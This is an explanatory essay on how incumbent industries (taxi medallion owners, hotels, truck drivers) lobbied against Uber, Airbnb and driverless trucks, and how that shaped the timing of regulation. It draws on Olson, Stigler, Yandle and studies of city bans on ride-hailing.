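# How displaced industries changed the timing of platform regulation, and which coalitions may shape AI rules

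## Incumbents, entrants and the timing of rules

Airbnb's founders first rented out space in a San Francisco apartment in 2007, and Uber launched its ride app in 2010. Both companies entered businesses that local governments had regulated for generations, and developers of driverless trucks have since been in much the same position in freight. The firms, workers and licence holders already in a market are its incumbents, and the newcomers are entrants. In all three markets, incumbents asked governments to act against the entrants. Political economists have long argued over how such pressure affects the resulting rules, and their debate is newly relevant now that workers and copyright owners want rules on artificial intelligence (AI).

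Uber and Airbnb are platforms whose software matches buyers with independent sellers. Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, described this model in *The “Sharing” Economy* (2016). Most sellers are individuals or very small firms. They often use something they already own, such as a home, so they can start selling with little new investment.

### What governments regulated before the entrants came

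American cities began limiting the number of taxis in the 1920s. Many more did so in the Great Depression, when so many unemployed workers took up cab driving that drivers fought over passengers at the kerb. According to the National Academies' *Between Public and Private Mobility* (2016), a review by a committee of transport experts, cities stopped issuing licences and waited for the number of cabs to fall back to match demand. The limits outlived the Depression because fleets and drivers, fearing for their incomes, resisted new licences. Where owners could sell a licence, it became an asset, known in New York and several other cities as a medallion. Other cities licensed companies, put franchises out to bid, or admitted anyone who qualified. In *Regulatory Overdrive*, Staley, Annis and Kelly (2018) reviewed the 2013 rules of 44 large cities and found that 38 fixed fares by law, 18 capped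 the number of cabs and nine used medallions. Protectionism does not seem to explain all of these rules. Of 18 cities that dropped their entry limits between the mid-1960s and the mid-1980s, 14 later brought limits back, at the airport or citywide, after new drivers crowded the taxi ranks and overcharged passengers.

Ride-hailing companies such as Uber and Lyft let drivers use their own cars and take bookings through an app. They often launched with heavy discounts and without asking regulators first. When Uber entered 22 college towns in late summer 2014, riders got their first five trips free. Telephone dispatch had shielded existing fleets, because a new firm needed many cars and a lot of advertising before it could answer calls quickly. The app removed that obstacle, and the cars needed no medallion. In *Taxi Regulation in the Age of Uber*, law professor Wyman (2017) notes that American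 regulators often wrote separate, lighter rules for app cars while leaving the old taxi rules in force.

Hotels faced a different limit, because zoning codes confined them to commercial districts. They also had to meet safety rules and collect occupancy taxes from guests. *Zoning for Disruption* (Peterson, 2023) dates Airbnb's start to October 2007, when Brian Chesky and Joe Gebbia rented out air mattresses for $80 a night during a design conference. By 2009 the site had about 2,500 listings, and hosts had started to offer whole homes as well as spare rooms. These short-term rentals put paying visitors in residential districts, and for years many of the bookings went untaxed.

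Trucks were once new entrants competing with railways, and *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), by the economist George Stigler, describes how the railways responded. Trucks worked almost entirely inside cities before 1925, but by 1930 they carried about 4 percent of freight between cities, and by the early 1930s every state limited their size and weight. Texas and Louisiana set a payload limit of 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with trains, and 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one. The federal government began licensing interstate carriers in the mid-1930s. The number of licensed carriers in operation fell from about 21,000 in 1944 to about 16,000 in 1959, even though the freight they hauled grew immensely.

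Most federal control over who could haul freight, and at what price, ended in the 1970s and early 1980s. The remaining safety rules, including limits on drivers' hours and a special licence for heavy vehicles, are designed for human drivers. Driverless-truck companies replace the driver with sensors and software. The incumbents with most to fear are therefore employees and owner-drivers, who have no scarce permits to sell.

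### Four dates

Asking whether lobbying made regulation come sooner has no answer until one says which event counts as regulation. Four dates are worth separating:

- **Entry** is the day the new company starts doing business in a place.
- **The first official response** is the first act by a public body aimed at the company: a warning letter, a fine, a lawsuit, a temporary permit.
- **The settled law** is the statute or binding ruling that fixes whether the business is legal and on what terms.
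- **Effective enforcement** begins when breaking the rules costs enough that most sellers comply.

Regulatory timing means the intervals between these dates, and the last interval can be long. California wrote the first state rules for ride-hailing companies in 2013, but in July 2015 a judge was still ruling on a $7.3 million penalty against Uber for withholding data the rules required.

Pressure from incumbents speeds up regulation when it makes one of the last three dates earlier than it would otherwise have been, and slows regulation down when it makes one later. It redirects regulation when it changes what the rule is about. For example, a council that set out to write insurance requirements might end up debating how many cars to allow. One campaign can do all three. The following example compares an invented city, where a ride-hailing company launches in month 0, with and without a lobbying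 campaign by taxi owners.

| | No taxi lobbying | Taxi owners lobby |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Month 0 | Month 0 |
| First official response | Month 14: council orders a study | Month 2: taxi office sends a cease-and-desist letter |
| Settled law | Month 26: permits, with insurance and driver checks | Month 50: permits, with a cap on cars |
| Effective enforcement | Month 32 | Month 60 |

The first response, a letter, comes quickly because one official can send it under the old taxi code. A new law needs a majority, and nothing passes for four years. The taxi owners' allies on the council vote down every bill that would legalize the ride-hailing company, and its riders write in to oppose every bill that would shut it down. The taxi owners' lobbying therefore brings the first response forward by a year but delays the final law by two. Whether lobbying appears to speed up or delay regulation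 depends on whether a researcher records only the first response or only the statute.

If inspectors impound the cars, every month without a law helps the taxi owners. But if nobody acts on the letter, the company keeps adding drivers and riders, and by month 50 a ban may no longer be possible.

### Why a few taxi owners can outweigh many riders

Taxi passengers far outnumber taxi owners, and they pay more when a limit on cabs raises fares. *The Logic of Collective Action*, by the economist Mancur Olson (1965), gives the best-known explanation of why the larger group so often loses. A favourable law benefits every member of a group, including those who did nothing to win it, so each member has a reason to leave the effort and expense to others. That reason grows stronger as the group gets larger.

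Suppose a law is worth V to a group, one member receives a fraction F of that value, and winning the law costs C. That member gains by paying the whole cost if F × V is greater than C, or equivalently if F is greater than C/V. For example, if a cap on cabs is worth $10 million to taxi owners and a campaign for it costs $500,000, C/V is 0.05. With five equal fleets, F is 0.2, and any one of them could fund the whole campaign and come out $1.5 million ahead. If the cap also costs 200,000 riders a total of $10 million, each loses $50. A contribution of $2.50 from every rider would pay for an equal campaign against the cap, but no single contribution changes the result, so few riders send one.

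Groups of unequal members organise more easily still, since one large fleet may gain enough from a campaign to run it even if the small ones contribute little. Olson called this a tendency towards the "exploitation" of the great by the small. Large groups need a private reward or penalty for each member, which he called a selective incentive. Unions have the picket line and, in some places, compulsory membership. The American Medical Association had its journal and help with malpractice suits. On this account, a few hotel chains can organise solely to influence the law, while truck drivers depend on a union that already exists for other reasons.

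The sociologist Pamela Oliver objects that size can also help a group act, because a larger group has more resources and more potential contributors. She adds that very large constituencies in the United States have produced much larger social movements than small ones. Olson's model works best when members are identical and each weighs a small gain against the burden of contributing. It is less useful for explaining the few unusually committed people who start movements, and a large group is more likely to contain enough of them.

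Platforms also complicate Olson's argument. *Collective action* (Olson 2008), an entry for a dictionary of economics, lists would-be entrants to a protected trade among the groups that almost always lack selective incentives. That describes a driver who wants a taxi licence and cannot get one, but not Uber, a single large firm with its own political interest. In the terms of his 1965 book, Uber is a "group of one", with nobody to free-ride on. It can also pay to organise people who would never organise themselves. The National Academies committee noted that free and discounted rides quickly build a customer base, which the company can then urge to speak out when regulators threaten its service. Where this user mobilisation works, the 200,000 riders with $50 each at stake start to matter politically.

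### What incumbents ask for

Stigler adds to Olson's account of which groups lobby by explaining what they ask for. He argued that an industry usually acquires its regulation and that the regulation works mainly for the industry's benefit. A cash subsidy attracts new firms that then share it, while a limit on entry keeps the gain among existing firms. Stigler therefore expected any industry or occupation with enough political power to seek control over entry. He also expected industries to ask for curbs on substitutes, price controls that stop members from undercutting one another, and sometimes subsidies.

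He tested the idea on the truck-weight limits of the early 1930s. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned more of them, where railway hauls were longer (so that trucks competed less with trains) and where roads were better. These three measures accounted for half of the variation among the 48 states in the limits for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks.

In a second test, Stigler used the year in which each state first regulated entry to 11 occupations, including barbers, dentists and nurses, to test whether larger and more urban occupations won licensing earlier. All the statistically significant estimates were consistent with this, but more than half of the estimates were not significant, and he said the results were not robust. He added that an organised opponent could "weaken, delay, or prevent" a licensing law, which is similar to the four-year deadlock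 in the invented city.

A critic writing in ProMarket points out that these regressions were very basic and that much of the entry and price regulation Stigler set out to explain disappeared within about a decade of his article. This is a serious problem for his argument if he is read as saying that industries always get their way, but less of a problem for the narrower claim that incumbents ask for entry limits and sometimes win them.

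Incumbents rarely campaign against competitors by saying that competition costs them money. Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) named the alliance they form instead with people who support the same rules on moral grounds. Baptists supported laws closing bars on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers supported the same laws because they gained customers when bars closed. Yandle, then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, had been surprised to meet industry representatives who feared that economists might succeed in abolishing costly rules.

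Yandle returned to the idea sixteen years later in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, arguing that lasting social regulation needs both groups because neither moral appeals nor campaign money is enough alone. The bootleggers care about the details of a rule. They want a ban on Sunday sales, but a ban on Sunday drinking would ruin them. His example is the 1977 Clean Air Act, which required scrubbers, costly devices that clean exhaust gas, at every new coal-fired power plant, including plants that burned clean coal. Most environmental groups celebrated, and so did producers of dirty eastern coal, whose product was no longer at a disadvantage. The coal producers had redirected the rule from how much a plant emits to what equipment it installs. Yandle also thought that bootleggers could leave the Baptists to watch over enforcement, so such an alliance would matter for the fourth date as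 well as the third.

### The problem of proof

If a city restricts short-term rentals after hotels lobby it, the restriction might have come anyway. Measuring how lobbying changed the timing would require knowing when the city would have acted without it, and nobody observes that date.

Peterson read the codes of 219 American cities and found that 110 had changed their rules on short-term rentals since Airbnb's rise. The most consistent predictor of regulation was the amount of Airbnb activity per resident. Hotel associations have the most reason to lobby where that activity is high, but so do neighbours tired of the noise and tenants worried about rents, and a council there could act for any of these reasons. The lack of a rule is also hard to interpret. Eleven of the 219 cities were in Arizona and Indiana, where state law barred cities from regulating short-term rentals at all, which is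 called pre-emption, so the lack of a city rule there doesn't show how hard anyone lobbied.

Market concentration can also lead to regulation. Staley and colleagues found that taxi ownership was more concentrated in cities that required permits for taxi companies, or that made new applicants prove a public need for their service. They read this as a sign that regulation limits competition, but conceded that already dominant fleets may have demanded the rules. The concession carries some weight because their publisher, the Institute for Justice, has sued cities over such rules.

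Researchers can compare cities under the same state law with stronger and weaker taxi lobbies, states that acted at different times, countries where similar companies met different courts, or one place before and after its incumbents organised. Studies of timing often use a hazard model, which estimates how soon an event happens and what makes it happen sooner or later. The model includes places where nothing has happened yet, which matters because dropping the 109 cities in Peterson's sample that had changed nothing would make regulation look quicker than it was. No model can rule out that cities with strong taxi lobbies also differ in other ways, such as their public transport or which party runs them. The most convincing comparisons would come from places where the incumbents' strength differed for reasons unrelated to the entrant.

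## What incumbents stood to lose and when they organised

Uber threatened an asset that many taxi owners had borrowed heavily to buy. Airbnb cost hotels some income, mostly on their busiest nights. Truck drivers are still mainly fighting a loss they expect. These differences help explain when each group organised.

### How a limit on taxis became a million-dollar asset

New York froze its taxi licences at 13,595 in 1937, three years after 2,000 drivers took over Times Square in a protest about pay and corruption. In *A Tale of Two Cities*, the economist Bagchi notes that some licences went unused and that the total then stayed at 11,787 from the 1940s until the 1990s. As the city grew, each cab earned more than it would have in open competition, and economists call this extra income an economic rent.

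A medallion's price is the value today of all the rent its owner expects to collect. If the rent is R a year and investors can earn a return of r elsewhere, next year's rent is worth R/(1+r) today and the following year's is worth R/(1+r)². Adding up every future year gives

V = R/r

With a rent of $50,000 and a return of 5%, V is $1 million, which is close to what New York medallions sold for in 2014. If a new competitor leads everyone to expect half the rent, the owner's income falls by $25,000 a year, but the medallion's price falls to $500,000 at once, because buyers pay only for the rent they expect. Even if everyone expects the rent to halve only after five years, the price drops by about $390,000 immediately.

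An owner who paid the full $1 million earned an ordinary 5% return. Most of the windfall had gone to whoever held the medallion while its price rose, so recent buyers could lose half their investment without having received much of the gain.

The same arithmetic shows why medallion owners had an unusually clear reason to spend money on lobbying. If the rent will halve unless the city restricts the apps, each ten-percentage-point rise in the chance of a restriction is worth $50,000 per medallion. That is $5 million to a fleet with 100 medallions and about $680 million across the 13,587 that New York had in 2015.

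High rents also attracted Uber. *Regulatory Distortion* (Anil and Ellison, 2022), a study of taxi rules in 250 American cities, found that Uber arrived significantly earlier where the rules kept new taxis out. Safety rules had no such effect. The taxi owners with the most to lose therefore tended to face Uber first, which complicates any comparison between cities with strong and weak taxi lobbies.

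### Prices and sales after Uber arrived

Uber entered both New York and Chicago in 2011. The table gives Bagchi's figures for sales between unrelated parties. The New York columns cover standard "independent" medallions, whose owners could hold only one and had to drive a minimum number of shifts.

| Year | New York, median price | New York, sales | Chicago, median price | Chicago, sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
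| 2010 | $610,000 | 169 | $183,000 | 354 |
| 2011 | $670,000 | 186 | $235,000 | 372 |
| 2012 | $705,000 | 107 | $347,000 | 507 |
| 2013 | $925,000 | 58 | $357,000 | 361 |
| 2014 | $980,000 | 50 | $325,000 | 89 |
| 2015 | $715,000 | 16 | $252,000 | 12 |
| 2016 | $570,000 | 25 | $60,000 | 30 |

Taxi medallion prices kept rising for two or three years after Uber arrived, but sales fell sooner. New York's median price rose 46% between 2011 and 2014, while the number of sales fell by almost three-quarters. Anil and Ellison found that sales often dropped before prices in other cities too, and suggest that uncertainty made people reluctant to trade. With so few sales, the median probably overstates what other owners could have got.

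Cities also sold medallions. In September 2013, Chicago offered 50 new ones at a minimum of $360,000 each and found no buyers. New York did better in February 2014, when it auctioned 168 medallions for wheelchair-accessible cabs at up to $965,000 each. But by December, Wyman notes, 58 buyers who had bid a total of $47 million in the city's recent auctions had backed out.

Officials were slow to accept the fall in taxi medallion prices. When WNYC's *Taxi Medallion Prices Drop 17%* (2014) reported the decline that November, a spokesperson for the city's Taxi and Limousine Commission called the findings "speculative" and "misleading". Yet New York City's *November 2014 Medallion Sales Chart* (2014) includes a foreclosure sale at $840,000, well below the peak of about $1 million. CBS News's *How much is a NYC taxi medallion worth these days?* (2017) reports that a medallion had sold for $241,000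 by March 2017.

Bagchi tried to measure how much of the fall was due to ride-hailing. For most of the period, neither Uber nor Lyft had to publish passenger numbers, so he used Google searches for "Uber" as a stand-in. He related monthly medallion prices to those searches, interest rates on medallion loans, taxi drivers' wages and, for New York, taxi fares. The rise in searches between 2013 and 2016 accounts for about $275,000 of the fall in the price of New York's independent medallions, or roughly four-fifths of it. For Chicago the estimate is about $320,000, slightly more than the whole fall.

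These are correlations without a comparison group, and anything else that worsened steadily over the same years would produce much the same pattern. Interest rates are unlikely to explain the decline in Chicago, where the rate on medallion loans fell. Chicago's medallions lost about 80% of their value and New York's about half, even though taxi revenue fell less in Chicago. Bagchi suggests this is because street hailing remained more useful in dense Manhattan and New York imposed stricter checks on app drivers. If the stricter checks did make a difference, regulation preserved part of the medallion's value, which is what owners were lobbying for.

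### How loans spread the loss

Many owners had bought with borrowed money. A driver who paid $1 million for a medallion, using $200,000 in savings and an $800,000 loan at 5%, would owe $40,000 a year in interest, which $50,000 in annual rent would cover. If the rent halved, the driver would need $15,000 a year from other earnings to pay the interest, and selling the medallion for $500,000 would leave a debt of $300,000. If the driver defaulted, the lender would take back an asset worth less than the loan.

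Falling medallion values brought lenders into the fight. Melrose Credit Union sued New York in November 2015, complaining that medallions had lost more than 40% of their value and that the market was "frozen". CBS News reported that lenders foreclosed on 39 medallions in 2016, more than three times as many as the year before. Owner-drivers whose savings had been ruined were more sympathetic than fleets, and New York later helped some of them with their debts.

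Drivers who leased a cab by the shift had no medallion to lose and could switch to driving their own car for Uber. Bagchi cites a shortage of drivers willing to lease as one cause of the collapse in medallion prices. The taxi lobby therefore represented owners and lenders more than cab drivers as a whole.

Only three taxi medallions changed hands in February and March 2017. Haggerty (2017), writing for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thought that owners either couldn't find buyers or were waiting for a recovery, and that the prospect of a government bailout could keep prices up.

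### Hotels lost their best nights

Hotels had no licence whose price could collapse, but they earned the equivalent of an economic rent on nights when a festival or holiday filled every room in town. A hotel can't add rooms for a weekend, so it raises prices. Airbnb hosts offer more rooms when prices are high.

In *The Rise of the Sharing Economy* (2013, later extended), Zervas, Proserpio and Byers measured Airbnb's effect on hotel revenue in Texas. They combined tax records of monthly room revenue at about 3,000 hotels, from 2003 to August 2014, with data on nearly 14,000 Airbnb listings. They used a method called difference in differences, comparing changes in hotel revenue between cities where Airbnb grew quickly and cities where it barely grew. They controlled for population, unemployment, wages, airport arrivals, hotel supply and each city's own trend.

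A 10% increase in Airbnb listings reduced hotel revenue by 0.39%, about a quarter of the effect of a 10% increase in hotel rooms. But listings in Austin grew from about 450 in 2010 to over 8,500 in 2014, which implies a loss of roughly 10% of hotel revenue there. Hotels responded mostly by cutting prices, by about 6% in Austin, and occupancy fell only slightly. Budget hotels, independent hotels and hotels without meeting rooms suffered most.

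Without an adjustment for city trends, the estimated effect is slightly positive and statistically insignificant. Zervas and colleagues explain that growing demand for places to stay raises both hotel revenue and Airbnb listings, which would hide Airbnb's harm to hotels. That is plausible, but it means the main estimate is reliable only if they modelled each city's growth correctly. Their evidence on peak nights is descriptive. Hotels in Austin lost some of their power to raise prices during the South by Southwest festival, even as attendance grew.

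Farronato and Fradkin (2022), in *The Welfare Effects of Peer Entry*, used daily prices and bookings from Airbnb and hotels in the ten largest markets to model how travellers choose and how hotels and hosts respond. They then calculated what would have happened without Airbnb. In 2014, Airbnb cost hotels 1.6% of revenue and up to 2.8% of variable profit (profit before fixed costs). The losses were concentrated in places like New York and on nights like New Year's Eve, when hotels were nearly full. Without Airbnb, 62% of its guests wouldn't have booked a hotel, and on busy nights the figure was 87%.

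Fradkin had worked for Airbnb and held its stock, and the company supplied the data, but the smaller loss may simply reflect a different set of cities. Because hotels have high fixed costs, a 2.8% cut in variable profit would be a larger percentage cut in what owners keep. Even so, few hotels faced losses close to those of taxi owners, whose wealth halved.

### Truck drivers and a loss that has yet to arrive

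A truck driver who loses work to a machine loses future wages. As an invented example, suppose a driver would earn $15,000 a year less in another job for 15 years, starting ten years from now. At a 5% rate of return, that loss is worth about $96,000 today. If the driver thinks it has a 30% chance of happening, the expected loss is about $29,000. The result depends heavily on the guessed date and probability, which nobody can check against a sale price. Forecasts of trucking jobs lost to automation differ for the same reason.

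### Why they organised at different times

Taxi owners had the largest stake, but that can't fully explain how quickly they organised. San Francisco's regulators ordered Uber to stop in October 2010, a few months after it launched, while medallion prices elsewhere were still climbing. Even professional observers underestimated the company. One well-known analyst valued it at $5.9 billion in 2014, two years before it raised money at $66 billion.

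Taxi owners could react quickly because they were already organised around a regulator and had a legal complaint, since the new cars were carrying passengers without taxi licences. New York's owners were also used to fighting new competition. Their lawsuit over a 2011 law that let a new class of green cabs pick up passengers outside central Manhattan delayed the first licences until June 2013. Medallion prices in those years may have been high partly because buyers expected such resistance to work.

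Hotels had less reason to organise quickly. Zervas and colleagues describe executives publicly dismissing Airbnb as a niche business or one that served different customers. The damage also varied by city. By 2015 Airbnb had more than 15% of available rooms in New York but less than 1% in St. Louis and Detroit, where hotels had little reason to pay for a national campaign. Hotels in some cities lobbied earlier, but the industry's national association did not plan a national campaign until 2016.

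Truck drivers acted earliest relative to when the technology came into use. In 2017 their union, the Teamsters, pressed Congress to leave heavy trucks out of a bill on self-driving vehicles, about eight years before a company began regular driverless deliveries on public roads in Texas. The drivers' expected loss was small and uncertain, but their union already existed and Congress was writing a law. Driverless-truck companies also had no customers yet to mobilise.

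### Why losing industries lobby harder

Governments mostly protect shrinking industries, such as steel, textiles and farming, even though strong and growing ones have more money for lobbying. *Entry and Asymmetric Lobbying* (Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud, 2007) explains this with a version of Stigler's point that a subsidy attracts new firms that take a share of it.

In their model a firm pays a cost to enter an industry and can't get it back. Say the cost is $100. In a growing industry, firms enter until each is worth exactly $100. If the incumbents then win a subsidy worth $30 a firm, more firms enter until the value is back to $100, and the lobbying has gained them nothing. In a shrinking industry a firm might be worth only $60. The same subsidy raises its value to $90, which is still less than the cost of entering, so no new firms enter and the incumbents keep the whole subsidy. Firms in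 shrinking industries therefore lobby harder.

The model also has an equilibrium in which every industry lobbies, but Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud think it unlikely because it leaves firms worse off when demand is weak. There is little direct evidence. In early work on American data, they and colleagues found that falling demand was linked to more lobbying only where investments were hard to recover, and only in some versions of the analysis.

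Taxis fit an extension of the theory better than its main version. Under the extension, incumbents lobby in good times as well as bad if the law bars entry. Medallion owners, for example, opposed green cabs while medallion prices were rising.

The theory helps to explain the hotels' delay. Travel demand was growing in many cities, and a ban on Airbnb would have made new hotels more attractive to build. According to Zervas and colleagues, a new hotel takes about four years from early planning to opening, so existing hotels would have kept the benefit for a while, and for longer where land or zoning makes building difficult. The theory would therefore predict that hotels lobbied hardest in places like New York.

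Truck drivers fit Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud's model less well. They say that training can count as the unrecoverable cost, which would explain why workers with specialised skills defend a declining trade. But in their model an industry lobbies once demand has fallen, and the Teamsters lobbied years before that.

### When losers can block a technology

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue in *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development* (2000) that economic losses alone rarely explain why societies block innovation. People who lose money but have no political power can't block a technology. People with secure power have little need to, because they can use that power to take a share of the gains. The people likely to block it are those who hold power and expect the technology to take it away.

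Acemoglu and Robinson's main examples are rulers. The governments of Russia and Austria-Hungary held back railways and industry in the nineteenth century because they feared the resulting political change, while Britain's landed elite felt safer and let industrialisation go ahead. In later work they added that rulers are least likely to block industrialisation when they either face strong political competition or are very secure, and most likely to block it in between.

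Applying this to interest groups in a democracy is a stretch, but useful. Taxi owners were economic losers with influence over city officials, who would keep their jobs whether people rode in a taxi or an Uber. On this view, the owners could win delays and hostile rules but were unlikely to stop ride-hailing altogether. Their influence also depended partly on an asset whose value was collapsing, which gave them a reason to fight early and to distrust promises of later compensation.

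Hotels fit the more secure group in the theory. Airbnb took some of their revenue, but they remained large employers and taxpayers with much the same access to politicians, so they lost little influence by waiting until 2016.

The Teamsters come closest to Acemoglu and Robinson's political losers. A union's dues and votes come from its members, so replacing drivers would weaken the union as well as cut drivers' pay. This gives the union a reason to act before driverless trucks arrive, while it is still at full strength. But it can't pass or veto a law on its own, and the politicians who can don't depend on truck drivers alone for their power.

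## City bans on Uber and the taxi industry's influence

Taxi owners rarely needed a new law to get officials to act against Uber, because city codes already governed who could carry passengers for money and how they could charge. According to the Texas A&M Transportation Institute (2017), taxi representatives argued that ride-hailing companies were operating illegally in an otherwise highly regulated market.

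Uber's way of entering cities invited this complaint. Paik, Kang and Seamans (2019) interviewed Uber managers, city officials and the taxi trade association for *Entrepreneurship, innovation, and political competition*. They learned that a launch team typically set up the business in about eight weeks, and sometimes as little as four days. Local managers usually dealt with regulators only afterwards.

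### The forms a ban took

Some hostile cities sent ride-hailing companies cease-and-desist letters. Others fined the companies, fined or arrested their drivers, or sued. State regulators sometimes did the same. The Washington Times (2012) reported that California fined Uber and two other companies $20,000 each in November 2012 over their hailing services.

Other cities legalized ride-hailing but copied so much of the taxi code into the new rules that companies left. Uber managers objected most often to fingerprint checks of drivers against FBI and state records. Results took four to eight weeks after the fingerprinting appointment, while Uber's private contractor finished a check in two to four days. The delay matters because Uber grows by signing up drivers quickly.

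Rules such as fingerprint checks are hard to classify because they may protect passengers but also protect taxi companies whose drivers have already passed them. Ride-hailing companies also had reason to exaggerate the burden. In April 2014 a smaller company, Sidecar, emailed its Washington customers that new regulations would force it out of the city. DCist, a local news site, reported that the city's taxi commission called the email a "PR stunt".

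### Washington's minimum fare

Uber launched in Washington DC in December 2011 with black luxury cars. At a public hearing on 11 January 2012, a cab driver asked why the company could charge more than taxis. Uber charged a base fare of $7 plus $3.25 a mile, while cabs charged $3 plus $1.50 a mile. Ron Linton, who chaired the D.C. Taxicab Commission, replied that Uber was "operating illegally", according to the Washington Examiner's *Uber towncar service illegal, DC official says* (2012).

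Linton told DCist that the city licensed taxis, which charged by time and metered distance, and limousines, which charged a fixed rate by appointment. He said Uber fit neither category. But the limousine rules let sedans charge by time and mileage if their operators registered the fares, so the case against Uber rested on a disputed reading of the code.

Two days after the hearing, Linton booked an Uber to the Mayflower Hotel, where his inspectors and several reporters were waiting. The inspectors gave the driver two $500 tickets and impounded the car, according to Washingtonian's *Former DC Taxi Commissioner Ron Linton Dies at 86* (2015). The first official response had come about a month after Uber entered the city.

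Mary Cheh, who chaired the city council's transportation committee, rebuked Linton and said the rules should change if Uber didn't fit them. In July she proposed an amendment to a bill modernising the city's taxis. It would have exempted Uber from the commission's regulation if the company estimated fares in advance, disclosed its rates, gave receipts and used licensed sedans. In exchange, sedans would have had to charge at least five times a taxi's opening charge, and more than a taxi for time and distance. The stated rationale, in the text published by TechCrunch (2012), was that sedans should be a premium service that "does not directly compete with or undercut taxicab service".

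The amendment would have set Uber's minimum fare at five times the $3 opening charge for a taxi, or $15. A trip that cost $9 by cab would have cost at least $15 by Uber, and on trips above the minimum, higher time and distance rates would still have kept Uber more expensive. Cheh told colleagues that the amendment preserved the status quo because Uber already had a $15 minimum, and she believed that Uber's local staff had accepted it. But Uber had just announced UberX, a cheaper service using hybrid cars, and the amendment would have kept it out of Washington. It also shifted the dispute from whether Uber could operate to how much it had to charge. That could have been worth more to taxi owners than a ban nobody enforced, because Uber could have operated legally but would have had a reason to stay out of the taxi business.

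On 9 July, the afternoon before the vote, Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, emailed riders the council members' phone numbers and email addresses. Several members said their offices had received more than 5,000 emails within about 18 hours, DCist reported. Cheh dropped the minimum fare but kept the provisions that made Uber legal, as she explained in Washingtonian's *Mary Cheh Speaks Out on Taxi Reform* (2012).

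The stated rationale is strong evidence that the minimum fare was meant to protect taxis, but weaker evidence that taxi owners had captured the council. TechCrunch suspected Cheh of trying to mend relations with the taxi lobby but offered no proof. She had sided with Uber in January, and her main bill required cabs to install new meters and take credit cards, despite furious protests from drivers. The council passed that bill the same day it dropped the minimum fare.

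In December 2012 the D.C. Council approved the *Sedan Class Amendment Act of 2012* (2013), a permanent law for app-booked sedans that took effect the following April. It limited the D.C. Taxicab Commission to rules needed for safety, consumer protection and a few similar purposes. The commission kept its power to define types of vehicle, however, and in August 2013 it proposed a definition of "sedan" that excluded the Toyota Prius and other economy cars. In its *Determination and Findings* (2013), the commission argued that cheap, unregulated cars would reduce the number of taxis available on the street and leave people without smartphones, including many older residents, with no way to get a ride.

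That is a legitimate public concern, and the rule would also have had much of the effect of the abandoned minimum fare. In Yandle's terms, residents without smartphones supplied the moral argument and taxi owners stood to profit.

The commission then proposed to allow UberX and similar services only if their drivers worked part-time and accepted closer checks. It lost again in October 2014, when the council legalised private-car services on terms much closer to what the companies wanted. Hundreds of taxi drivers planned a rolling protest, organised by a local branch of the Teamsters union, according to Roll Call's *D.C. Council Clears Road for Uber* (2014). The law took effect in March 2015, more than three years after Uber arrived.

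Taxi drivers' complaints probably sped up the first response, since Linton declared Uber illegal in response to one. Their effect on the later laws is harder to judge, because Washington would have had to rewrite its rules for app-booked cars anyway. The drivers also organised late. A group approached the Teamsters only in October 2013, and more than 2,000 drivers eventually paid $25 a month for representation. Olson's theory would predict this delay, because the benefit was split among thousands of drivers and each had only a small share.

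### Which cities banned Uber

Paik and colleagues studied why some cities banned ride-hailing while others accepted it, even though taxi companies opposed it everywhere. They started with 208 American markets that Uber entered between 2011 and 2015, then dropped loosely defined regions such as "Greater Maine", leaving 174 cities. Their count covers only UberX and similar services, so it excludes the Washington sting against a black car.

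They coded a city as banning ride-hailing if it did so officially or in practice, including through letters, fines, arrests or lawsuits. A new rule also counted as a ban if it led at least one company to leave, even if Uber stayed and kept operating illegally. They searched 8,183 news articles and coded each city three times, with high agreement. By this measure, 62 cities, or 36%, banned ride-hailing soon after Uber entered.

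Their main explanation is political competition. Mayors who expect a close election have reason to please the many voters who like cheap rides, while mayors who win term after term have less to fear from those voters and have had longer to build ties with local taxi companies. They measured political competition by how many terms the mayor had won when Uber arrived.

Paik and colleagues used a logit model to estimate the odds of a ban, meaning the chance of a ban divided by the chance of no ban. The coefficient on mayoral terms is 0.397, so each extra term multiplies the odds by e^0.397, or about 1.5. In a city that is average on every measure, each extra term raises the chance of a ban by about 4.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.0 to 5.9 points. That is a large change, since the two figures imply that such a city started with roughly a 13% chance of a ban. In a separate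 comparison, cities whose mayors had been elected at least three times were 19 points more likely to ban ride-hailing than otherwise similar cities, though the interval runs from 1 to 40 points.

The link was weaker in large cities, where journalists, experts and consumer groups can more easily challenge a mayor. With a four-term mayor, the predicted chance of a ban was 46% in smaller cities and 11% in larger ones. The link was also weaker where unemployment was high, perhaps because a new source of work was harder to turn away. Both differences are of borderline statistical significance.

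The number of terms is an imperfect measure of competition. Some mayors win repeatedly because they give voters what they want, and a long-serving mayor might defend the existing taxi code out of habit, without any help from taxi companies. In many places the mayor didn't make the decision personally. Paik and colleagues controlled for the formal power of the mayor's office, and their results barely changed. But that control doesn't test whether long tenure mattered more where mayors had more power, as their explanation would predict.

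The result fits Acemoglu and Robinson's view that leaders who face strong competition are less likely to block a new technology. The model can't show whether very secure leaders also stop resisting, because its curve can only rise or only fall as terms increase.

### A few large taxi companies

Two control variables, the total yearly revenue of a city's taxi companies and their revenue per company, give more evidence about the taxi industry's own influence. Bans were more likely where revenue per company was higher (coefficient 0.941). With revenue per company held constant, bans were less likely where total revenue was higher (coefficient −0.023). Both coefficients are statistically significant, though the second is small for each unit of revenue.

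This seemingly odd pattern arises because the model holds one revenue measure constant while varying the other. Higher total revenue at the same revenue per company means more companies, while higher revenue per company at the same total revenue means fewer. Both results therefore suggest that bans were more likely where a few large firms ran the taxi business than where many small ones did.

Two hypothetical cities each have $10 million in yearly taxi revenue. One has four companies with $2.5 million each, and the other has 20 companies with $500,000 each. If the study's figures are in millions of dollars, as their size suggests, the odds of a ban would be about 6.6 times higher in the city with four companies.

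Olson's argument predicts this, because a company can expect a quarter of the benefit from a ban if it is one of four, but only a twentieth if it is one of 20. If the amount of money in the industry had swayed officials, bans should have been more common where total revenue was higher, regardless of the number of firms.

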